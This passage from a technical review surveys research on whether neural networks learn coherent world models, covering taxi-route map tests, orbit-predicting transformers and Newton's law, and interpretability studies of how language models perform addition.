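| Threshold | Random walks: compression precision | Random walks: distinction recall | Shortest paths: compression precision | Shortest paths: distinction recall |
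|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

A low threshold makes compression easier and distinction harder, because the model accepts nearly everything after both histories. Vafa and colleagues point out that no threshold gives any of the models a good score on every measure. The shortest-path model falls far short at every threshold, but the random-walk model comes fairly close at 0.01%. It looks much less coherent at the 1% threshold used for the main results. Balogh and Jelasity call the threshold ad hoc, and their chess test avoids it by checking only whether the model's top move is legal.

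The compression test is also so strict that a model could agree with itself on 99.9% of tokens and still fail on most pairs. Suppose that continuations average 85 moves, so that 30 of them contain 2,550 tokens. If each token independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling below the threshold, a pair would pass with probability $0.999^{2550}$, or about 8%.

Exact recovery may be too much to expect. Balogh and Jelasity cite a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold, which implies that no single learner can recover every language that finite automata describe from valid sequences alone. A learner can still, in principle, learn to produce only valid sequences, though not necessarily all of them. Gold's theorem is less of an obstacle for a street map, because a learner that knows the maximum number of intersections has only finitely many maps to choose from.

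People's mental maps would probably fail these tests too. Someone who knows Manhattan well may still give different directions from the same corner after arriving by an unfamiliar route, and few residents could list the legal turns at every intersection. A driver can look at the street signs after a wrong turn, whereas the model has only its list of moves. One use Vafa and colleagues have in mind is learning something new about the world from a model trained on scientific data. The comparison with people matters less for that use, because a scientist who wants to extract a map needs it to be right.

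### The map inside the random-walk model

A low compression score does not show which part of the computation went wrong, so Beckmann and colleagues examined the random-walk model's activations. To get a direction for each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits to it and subtracted the overall average. For 99.6% of intersections, finding the best match among these averages correctly identified the taxi's current intersection at least 90% of the time.

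They then tested whether the model uses this encoded position:

1. They chose two intersections, each one move from the same destination but in a different compass direction.
2. With the taxi at the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the activations and added the second one's.
3. They checked whether the model now chose the move that would reach the destination from the second intersection.

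It did so in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when the edit used the directions of random intersections and 0% without an edit. The encoded position therefore has the same kind of causal role as the board in Othello-GPT.

The model also encodes the streets. Eight linear probes, one for each compass direction, predicted which intersection a legal move would lead to, with 89% accuracy at intersections excluded from their training. A separate part of the activations encodes the direction of the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed that part, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the taxi reached only 23% of distant destinations, down from 94%.

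The model's weak point is how it stores positions. The directions that represent about 4,500 intersections lie mostly in 244 dimensions, so they overlap. On ordinary rides, the signal for the true intersection is much stronger than the signals for the others. It weakens when a taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination. Another intersection's signal can then become the strongest, and the model may choose a move that is legal there but not at the taxi's true location.

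Random walks rarely put a taxi at least 60 moves into a ride with at least 20 still to go. Such states make up 0.1% of the states in rides like those used for training. In rides like those used to reconstruct the maps, they make up 5.4% of the states but account for 57% of the rides that go wrong with an illegal move.

Many position errors don't lead to illegal moves. The model gives similar encodings to intersections with the same legal moves, so a move that is legal at the mistaken intersection is often legal at the true one. The model also uses its recent positions, which can correct the error before it leads to an illegal move.

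The model can recognise that two routes end at the same intersection and still fail the compression test, because it goes wrong later, on long continuations. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the activations encoded the correct shared intersection after both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and changed only the destination, compression was 0.98 for destinations at most four moves away and 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away.

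Losing track of its position doesn't explain all of the random-walk model's failures. When Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's direction after each move, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, still well short of 1. The model thus has and uses an accurate map, but its predictions are not fully coherent, because two histories that lead to the same state can still produce different predictions some distance ahead.

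The phrase "incoherent map" fits the models trained on shortest paths much better. In the shortest-path model, the same method could identify the current intersection at least 90% of the time for only 13% of intersections, compared with 17% in the noisy model. Probes for where each move leads were right 24% of the time in the shortest-path model and 12% in the noisy one. A trained linear probe identifies the current location in the shortest-path model far more accurately than the averages do, which fits the high scores Vafa and colleagues reported. But edits along the probe's directions changed the next move as intended less often than edits based on the averages, so the model seems to make little use of the information the probe detects. Both models encode the direction of the destination, which may help them find good routes without an accurate map.

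### Training for coherence

Some researchers have tried to make models more coherent by changing what the models learn to predict. In multi-token prediction, a model learns to predict several tokens at once, which should encourage it to encode histories similarly if they lead to the same future. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* tested this on the shortest-path rides. Compression precision rose from 0.108 to at most 0.119, a gain within the margin of error, and with 1% detours, the share of valid routes rose from 0.692 to 0.716.

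The method can also blur important differences. One toy example had two routes, A–C–E and B–D–E. A small model trained to predict two steps ahead strengthened a connection from A to D that was never in the data, because C and D both lead to E. To discourage such shortcuts, the study also trained the model to make its predictions of later steps closer to the activations it computes after reading the tokens in between. This raised compression to 0.143 and valid routes to 0.733, but distinction precision was 0.285, below the 0.357 for ordinary training.

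In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a transformer to make its next activations predictable from its current activations and the next token. They prove that if a model met this goal and predicted every next token perfectly, it would have to encode the full belief state, as in the work on hidden Markov processes. Ordinary transformer training does not guarantee this.

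On the random-walk rides, Teoh and colleagues measured compression scores of 0.71 for this method, 0.65 for ordinary training and 0.64 for multi-token prediction. Beckmann and colleagues retested two of these models with the original code and found a smaller gain, from 0.523 to 0.556. The method did reduce position errors on difficult rides, from 0.56% of steps to 0.24%. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that better training data could also help, such as more rides in which the taxi is still far from its destination after many moves.

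## Planetary orbits: accurate trajectories without Newton's law

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves around the Sun in an ellipse, which let astronomers predict its position accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also covers tides and falling objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a next-token predictor trained on orbits also learns the law behind them. Their model predicted orbits almost perfectly, but when they trained it further to predict forces, its answers fit no sensible law of gravity. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how the model receives positions and how much of the past it can use. They found that a similar model had learned something close to Kepler's ellipses.

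### How a model extends a few examples

The taxi-ride tests examined models on the task they were trained for, while Vafa, Chang and colleagues examined how a trained model learns a new task through fine-tuning, or further training on new examples. A few examples don't determine the answer for every other input, so any learner has to favour some patterns over others, and these preferences are called its inductive bias.

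Suppose the lamp tracker from the first section learns a new task from two examples, in which the answer is 7 after "press wait" and 3 after "wait wait". If it bases its answer on the lamp's state, it will also answer 7 after "press press press", because the lamp is on in both cases. With a table of whole histories, the two examples would provide no basis for that answer.

The inductive bias probe applies this idea many times over. For a world with finitely many states, it works as follows:

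1. The researchers give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 histories, each with the label of the state it leads to.
3. They record the copy's predictions for other histories.
4. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels and compare the predictions for pairs of histories.

A model respects the state if it gives the same prediction for two histories that lead to the same state. It distinguishes states if its predictions for different states often differ. Each property has a score, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for an uninformative one.

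### Ten million solar systems

Each training sequence describes a star with up to ten planets. The orbits are shaped like those of known planets around other stars and range in size from 0.3 to 42 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from Earth to the Sun. The sequence lists positions at intervals of a week or six months, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 bins. It contains no velocities, masses or forces.

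The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. After it had continued from its own predictions for 100 steps, its squared error was still about a thousandth of the error from assuming that each planet had stayed where it was last seen.

In Newton's mechanics, the state of a planet and its star consists of their masses, relative position and relative velocity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of the model, each on a different weighted sum of these numbers. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

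The researchers then fine-tuned the model on gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the star, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant. Doubling the distance divides the force by four.

For the eight planets of our solar system, the model received the correct force at 1% of the points and had to predict the rest. The researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1. The model therefore only had to learn that the force points towards the Sun and how its strength varies along the orbit, but its predictions were poor. A simple method with access to the true state did well by using the known forces at the two most similar states.

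In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the model on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of the model's predictions:

| Source | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
| Sample 1 | $r\,\big(1.45+\sin(1/\sin(r-0.24))\big)\,/\,(1+m_2 r)$ |
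| Sample 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Sample 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| Sample 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| Sample 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. When the researchers ran the same search on the predictions of the method that was given the true state, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

All five samples came from the same test systems and the same fine-tuned model, so the formulas probably differ because no short formula fits the model's predictions well and the search found a different poor fit each time. Vafa, Chang and colleagues read too much into the formulas when they conclude that the model behaves as if it used a different law for each sample.

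The test of force strength also has a problem because the force is proportional to the planet's mass, which the model can't work out from the positions. The mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit around a much heavier star, just as light and heavy objects fall at the same rate. The researchers partly compensated by including two labelled points from each test system in the fine-tuning data.

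Another version of the experiment largely avoids the problem by using pairs of bodies with more similar masses. Both bodies then move noticeably around their common centre, so their orbits are enough to determine both masses. The results were nearly the same, and the recovered formula was $m_1 e^{-r}$. With $r$ in AU, this formula makes the force at 2 AU 37% of the force at 1 AU, and the force at 20 AU about 0.005% of the force at 10 AU. Under Newton's law, both figures are 25%.

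The study also tried three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and most of its predictions for the other points were poor. The prompt called the values "outcomes" and didn't mention force, so this tested whether the models would recognise gravity without being told, not whether they knew the law.

### Lines of positions and Othello boards

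Vafa, Chang and colleagues also applied the probe to simpler worlds. In one, a walker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of two to five positions. Five types of network learned to make only legal moves. Their probe scores were high on the shortest lines but fell as the lines got longer, and the transformer did worst.

The researchers compared networks trained to predict Othello moves with untrained ones. Besides running the probe, they fine-tuned the networks on three questions about the board: which colour has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more discs along the edges. The table shows the results for the transformer.

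| Transformer | Respects state | Distinguishes states | More discs | Top or bottom half | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% | 85.5% | 96.7% |
| Trained on Othello games | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% | 96.5% | 99.6% |

Training on Othello did not strengthen the transformer's bias towards the board, according to the probe's scores. But it made the transformer much better at answering questions about the board, which suggests that the network had learned something useful about it. The random labels may explain part of this conflict, because two boards that differ by one disc can get opposite labels, while the three questions usually have the same answer for both. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that a network has no internal board, especially given the successful edits to Othello-GPT.

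The researchers suspected that the networks group states by their legal next tokens. To test this, they scored how well the networks distinguished boards with the same legal moves and, separately, boards with different ones. The transformer scored 0.46 on boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 on boards with different ones. All five types of network showed such a gap, both in Othello and on the line of five positions, where the three middle positions allow the same moves.

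We would expect this from training on next-token prediction alone. However, boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common, and the three middle positions on the line are neighbours. Some of the gap may come from these similarities rather than from the legal moves themselves.

### Predicting an orbit without a force

Kepler's method predicts a planet's position without using force at all. Someone who has seen enough of the orbit can measure its period $T$, the orientation of the ellipse, half its length $a$, and its eccentricity $e$, which is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 for a very elongated ellipse. The position at time $t$ after the planet's closest approach to the star then follows from

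$$E - e\sin E = \frac{2\pi t}{T}, \qquad x = a(\cos E - e), \qquad y = a\sqrt{1-e^2}\,\sin E$$

The first equation gives the angle $E$, and the other two turn it into coordinates with the star at the origin. For an orbit with $a = 1$ AU and $e = 0.5$, $E$ is about 2.02 radians a quarter of a period after closest approach, which puts the planet at (−0.94, 0.78).

Vafa, Chang and colleagues generated their training orbits by solving this equation. Their simulated planets do not attract one another, so every orbit is an exact ellipse. The data therefore do not favour a model based on Newton's law over one based on Kepler's ellipses.

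### Smoothness, stability and locality

Liu and colleagues looked for why force did not emerge and identified three assumptions that the original transformer lacked. The first, which they call spatial smoothness, is that the network should treat nearby positions as similar. The original transformer has a separate token for each of the 7,000 bins and initially represents each token with a random list of numbers, so the network starts with no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501.

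A linear probe on the trained model's token lists recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. On the resulting map, a circular orbit appeared as four blurry clusters. The model's accurate forecasts suggest that it distinguishes positions much more finely than the map does, so it may encode them in a nonlinear form that the probe misses.

Liu and colleagues studied the effect of the bins in small transformers trained on sine waves. With $D$ training tokens and $V$ bins, the error of the learned map was approximately

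$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

Doubling the number of bins thus requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Fewer bins improve the map but make the positions coarser. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers, which already contain the map, and trained the network to reduce the squared error of its predictions.

This change made the network less stable. When it continued an orbit from its own predictions, small errors grew until planets crashed into the star or flew away. To fix this, the researchers added random noise to the input positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors. They then gave each network 50 positions and measured how far its next 50 predictions were, on average, from the true positions. With the best noise level, networks that used ordinary numbers beat the best token-based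 ones for every amount of training data. Without noise, they could do worse than token-based networks when data were plentiful, which may be why Vafa, Chang and colleagues had found that tokens worked better.

The remaining assumption is temporal locality, which means that the next position depends only on the recent past. If the time step $\Delta t$ is short, Newton's mechanics gives the next position as

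$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}_t\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The acceleration $\mathbf{a}_t$, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, bends the path towards the star. Two positions are therefore enough to predict the next one. Liu and colleagues limited how many earlier positions the network could use, and trained linear probes for the force and for the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse.

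| Positions available to the network | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The change between these extremes was gradual. Liu and colleagues call the network given two positions Newtonian and the one given 100 Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

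The probes do not fully justify the names. Liu and colleagues did not edit the encoded force or ellipse to check whether the predicted orbit changed. All their simulated stars pull equally strongly, so the network could not have learned how force depends on mass. A network given only two positions also has almost no way to predict the next one without computing the acceleration. The experiment is still good evidence that the same kind of network, trained on the same orbits, can learn different models depending on how much of the past it uses.

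Liu argues in the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that world models are not unique. People can predict the flight of a ball by extending its curve, without calculating forces. By this reasoning, the Keplerian network has a world model of orbits, but physicists prefer Newton's law because it covers many other situations, including chaotic motion, where extending a simple curve fails. Liu therefore suggests training on more varied tasks and using designs in which part of the network attends only to the recent past.

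A model may also need its designer's help to recover Kepler's ellipses. Freeborn compares two learned models that both predict observations of planets with some success. Only the model with Kepler's geometry built in provides an orbit's eccentricity, so this success depends partly on an assumption that Kepler had to discover.

### Does fine-tuning reveal what a model has learned?

A fine-tuned model might predict forces badly because fine-tuning destroyed information that the original model had. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Observer Effect in World Models* by repeating the orbital experiment. They compared fine-tuning with a linear probe that left the network unchanged, on 50 test sets outside the range of the training data.

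| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the network's activations | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

Fine-tuning mostly changed the deeper layers, where it weakened the encoding of speed and distance but not of mass. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned model's predictions correlated at about −0.9 with the true force, as if the Sun were pushing the planet away.

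So poor force predictions after fine-tuning do not prove that the original network lacked the information. But the linear probe did not recover Newton's law cleanly either. Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave several formulas, and the best one added an unexplained sine term to $0.1/r^2$. In a simpler one, $1/(1/r + 1.16)$, the force grows by 30% as the distance doubles from 1 to 2. Internò and colleagues also didn't compare the trained network with an untrained one, or edit the encoded force to see whether the predicted orbit would change, so their result shows that force can be decoded from the network but not that the network uses it.

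A probe can find information that a model would never apply to a new problem, but Vafa, Chang and colleagues wanted to know what the model would apply. The model's failed force predictions matter to a scientist who plans to fine-tune a model on scarce data, even if a probe could have done better.

Changing the original training can make fine-tuning work better. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several token-based models on 25 force labels per orbit. They scored the predicted force directions from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (exactly right). An ordinary model averaged 0.34. The average was 0.54 for a model trained to predict positions relative to the star, with an extra training goal that made changes in its activations follow each body's movement. Each score comes from a single training run. The model with the best force directions had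 more than twice the squared position error of another model when predicting orbits.

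## Addition in language models: one algorithm or many heuristics

Schoolchildren learn a general procedure for adding numbers of any length. They add the last digits, carry a 1 if necessary and move left. A language model could do something similar, but it could also memorise answers or combine many rules that each narrow down the answer. Two groups studied some of the same models and reached conclusions that sound opposed. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that the models combine many such rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics". Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found an algorithm that adds numbers like angles on a clock.

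### Finding the arithmetic circuit

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without training them further. Each prompt has two whole numbers from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operations and an equals sign, as in "226 - 68 =". They kept only problems whose answer is a single token, so the model must produce it in one pass. Llama3-8B gets 97% of these additions and 96% of the subtractions right, while GPT-J gets 23% and 9%. The researchers used problems that the model answers correctly to find the circuit, the parts of the model that do the arithmetic.

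Researchers ran the model on a problem whose answer is 158 and replaced the output of a single component with its output on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the probability of 158 falls or that of 38 rises, the component matters. In Llama3-8B, six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication took 20. The most general of these heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. Feed-forward networks in the second half of the model then compute the answer at that position, where a linear probe can read it from layer 16 onwards.

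The researchers then replaced all activations outside the circuit with their averages over many problems. The circuit alone preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer relative to the highest-scoring token. In each of the later feed-forward networks, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the total, were enough.

### Working out 226 − 68 from overlapping rules

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each important neuron's activity against the two numbers in the problem. They found several kinds of heuristic:

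- **Range:** the neuron responds when one of the numbers, or the result, lies in a certain interval.
- **Remainder:** it responds when a number or result leaves a certain remainder, for instance when the first number is even.
- **Digit pattern:** it responds to certain digits in certain places, such as a 5 in the tens place.
- **Identical numbers:** it responds when both numbers are the same, and in subtraction it raises the score of 0.
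- **Several results:** in division, it raises the scores of two to four unrelated answers.

Neurons that respond to the result often raise the scores of the matching answers directly. Those that respond to only one of the numbers often pass information to later layers instead.

For 226 − 68, one neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B is highly active because the result lies between 150 and 180. Detecting this doesn't require exact subtraction, since the rough sizes of the two numbers are enough. The last digit of the result depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, 6 and 8, and must be 8. These two rules still leave 158, 168 and 178, so the model needs at least one more, such as a rule that favours a 5 in the tens place. If each matching rule adds 1 to a result's score, the totals are:

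| Result | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | 5 in the tens place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 178 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The model combines many more neurons than this, with unequal effects, but the principle is the same. No single neuron has to compute 158.

### Switching off the heuristics

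An automatic test matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one heuristic. A match was fairly easy to get, because the list of heuristics includes many possible ranges, digit patterns and remainders, and the problems that fit a heuristic needed only a 60% overlap with those on which the neuron contributed most. Experiments that switch neurons off provide stronger evidence.

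When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on problems that fit the heuristic fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other problems. The model still solved most of the problems that fit because other heuristics also applied to them, and because some neurons don't respond to every problem that fits their heuristic.

For each problem in another test, the researchers switched off neurons whose heuristics applied to it. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons with other heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 applicable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

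Problems the model got wrong had more applicable neurons, on average, than problems it got right, but those neurons together contributed slightly less to the correct answer's score. The researchers had expected that the model might fail when too few heuristics applied.

Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different stages of training, so Nikankin and colleagues could see when the heuristics appeared. They examined copies from step 23,000, the earliest they found to be good at arithmetic, to step 143,000, the end of training. The final set of heuristic neurons developed gradually. On average, the neurons that each earlier copy shared with the final model accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution to its performance. Switching off the neurons whose heuristics applied to a problem greatly reduced accuracy at every stage, so the heuristics do not seem to have replaced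 an earlier method. There was also no sudden change to a more general solution of the kind seen in grokking.

### Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues had already found a regular pattern in how models add. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of numbers up to 260, reaching 99.7% accuracy, and examined how each layer changes the scores of possible answers. For "Put together 15 and 93", one layer raised the scores of all even numbers, another favoured numbers ending in 8, and most gave higher scores to numbers near the correct answer, 108.

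A Fourier transform describes such a list of scores as a sum of waves. A wave with a period of 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, a wave with a period of 10 raises the scores of numbers with a particular last digit, and a much longer wave raises the scores of numbers of roughly the right size. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

To test whether the model needs these waves, Zhou and colleagues removed either the long ones or the short ones (those with periods of about 10 or less). The table shows the resulting accuracy.

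| Where they removed the waves | Without long waves | Without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Feed-forward networks | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The feed-forward networks thus mainly supply the approximate size of the answer, and attention does more to determine the last digit. The model's errors fit this division. Without long waves in the feed-forward networks, it was often wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, its errors were smaller than 6.

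The short waves come from training on general text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on the same sums, it reached only 94.4% accuracy, had no short waves, and gave many answers that were off by one. A smaller GPT-2 model trained from scratch reached 54%. When they gave this smaller model the pretrained model's token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) and trained the rest from scratch, it reached 100% in all five runs. Language models represent the months in a circle because of how words occur together, and something similar may produce the periodic pattern for numbers.

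### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. With some instructions in the prompt, the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. The researchers found that the activations for a number $a$ approximately follow

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

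where the periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The brackets contain nine values: the number itself and its position on four circles. The matrix $C$, which the researchers fitted by regression, turns these values into the model's thousands of activations. With only one circle, the formula describes an ordinary helix, shaped like a spring, on which a number moves round the circle and upwards as it increases.

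To test whether the model uses the helix, researchers gave it a prompt such as "20 + 59" and replaced the activations at 20 with those for 36, which should raise the model's score for the answer 95. They then repeated the test with activations calculated from the helix formula. In GPT-J, the helix produced 86% of the effect of the real activations. Four circles without the straight-line component produced 82%, and a polynomial with the same number of values produced 37%. A helix fitted to numbers in a shuffled order had no useful effect.

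The helix doesn't capture everything the model encodes about numbers. It produced 95% of the full effect for subtracting 23, but only 66% for multiplying by 1.5. A general statistical summary of the activations did better on the multiplication task, at 85%.

### Adding numbers on a clock

Each circle in the helix works like a clock face. On the circle with a period of 10, each step is 36 degrees. In the sum 36 + 59, the number 36 is at the same position as 6, at 216 degrees, and 59 is at the same position as 9, at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. This is the position of 5, so the sum ends in 5.

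With a period of 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees. They add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on this circle, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The period-10 circle helps prevent such errors because it places the last digits much farther apart.

A network that stores angles as sines and cosines could add them with the identity

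$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

Constructing the helix for the sum from the helices for the two numbers requires multiplication, which a weighted sum cannot do, so the feed-forward networks would need their non-linear functions. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for both numbers to the last position. Feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 construct the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the possible answers.

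At some layers, the nine-value helix for $a+b$ reproduced the effect of the activations at the last position better than a general 27-value summary did. The researchers also found that 1% of the neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. They then replaced these neurons' inputs with fitted functions of $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, each combining a linear part and waves with the same four periods. The model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

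Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the exact step that combines the two helices, so it remains a hypothesis that the models use the trigonometric identity. The helix for the sum also fitted Llama3.1-8B less well than the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama uses a different kind of feed-forward network.

GPT-J's errors are consistent with the clock method. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Subhash Kantamneni reports that 45.7% of its incorrect numerical answers were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. The researchers ruled out a failure to carry as the cause. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose errors were all multiples of 10. But a bag of heuristics could produce the same errors. In the worked example, without the rule for the tens digit, 158 would tie with 168 and 178.

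### Modular addition in small networks

Researchers first found the clock method in one-layer transformers trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round after reaching a maximum. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark credit the discovery to Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), and note that Liu and colleagues found in 2022 that such networks generalise when they represent numbers as circles.

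On a clock with $P$ positions, a network can score each possible answer $c$ by

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{P}\right)$$

The score is highest when $c$ is the correct answer. The same formula covers all $P^2$ pairs of numbers, so this is one compact method, like the lamp tracker. A real network, however, might add up the scores from several waves with different frequencies.

Even modular addition has more than one compact solution. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that some one-layer transformers use an algorithm they called "Pizza", in which the feed-forward layer converts waves at half the required frequency into waves at the full frequency. So a network can learn a general procedure other than the one researchers expect.

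A language model must also track the size of a sum, because ordinary sums don't wrap round, and arithmetic makes up only a small part of its training text. Training only on addition doesn't guarantee a compact method either, since GPT-2-XL learned little more than a good approximation when Zhou and colleagues trained it that way from scratch.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, adds numbers. They trained a second model that approximates Haiku's feed-forward networks with 30 million features, most of which are inactive on any given input. They could then trace which features affect which others on a particular prompt, and test the result by changing features in the original model.

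For "36 + 59", they found two parallel paths:

1. One path works with approximate sizes. It combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and concludes that the sum is near 92.
2. The other works with last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The last-digit path resembles a memorised addition table for single digits, but the model does not carry a 1 as people do on paper.

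When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same features as before, so the explanation was wrong. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned its actual method of adding through a separate part of training. A model's description of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence about whether it uses a general algorithm.

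The feature for adding 6 and 9 covers only one pair of last digits, but it is also active in tables, astronomical measurements and journal citations. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model can also use a sum as an intermediate result, for example when it multiplies 4 + 5 by 3.

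Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even then, it reveals just a small fraction of what the model does. Their results show that these two paths exist, but not how much of the model's arithmetic they account for.

### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tests whether a model uses the same heuristic neurons for arithmetic written in symbols, as word problems and in Python code. Accuracy depended on the format. On multiplication, Llama-3-8B solved 75% of the problems in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in words.

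The researchers ranked the neurons separately for each format and found a shared set near the top of all three rankings. Switching off the shared neurons damaged performance, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. For addition and subtraction, the model performed nearly as well with only the shared neurons active in the later feed-forward networks as with all the neurons there active. These tests left attention and the earlier layers intact.

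Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that most failures come from the activity of a shared circuit, rather than from the model using different circuits for different formats.

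The two runs had the same answer, and the copied activations came from the layers that compute and output it. The high recovery rate therefore shows that different formats encode the answer in the same neurons, but the model may still arrive at it in different ways. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats, though partial agreement was much higher.

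### Do the accounts conflict?

The same neuron can be a heuristic neuron and part of a clock. Suppose its input is the wave

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(a+b-5)}{10}\right)$$

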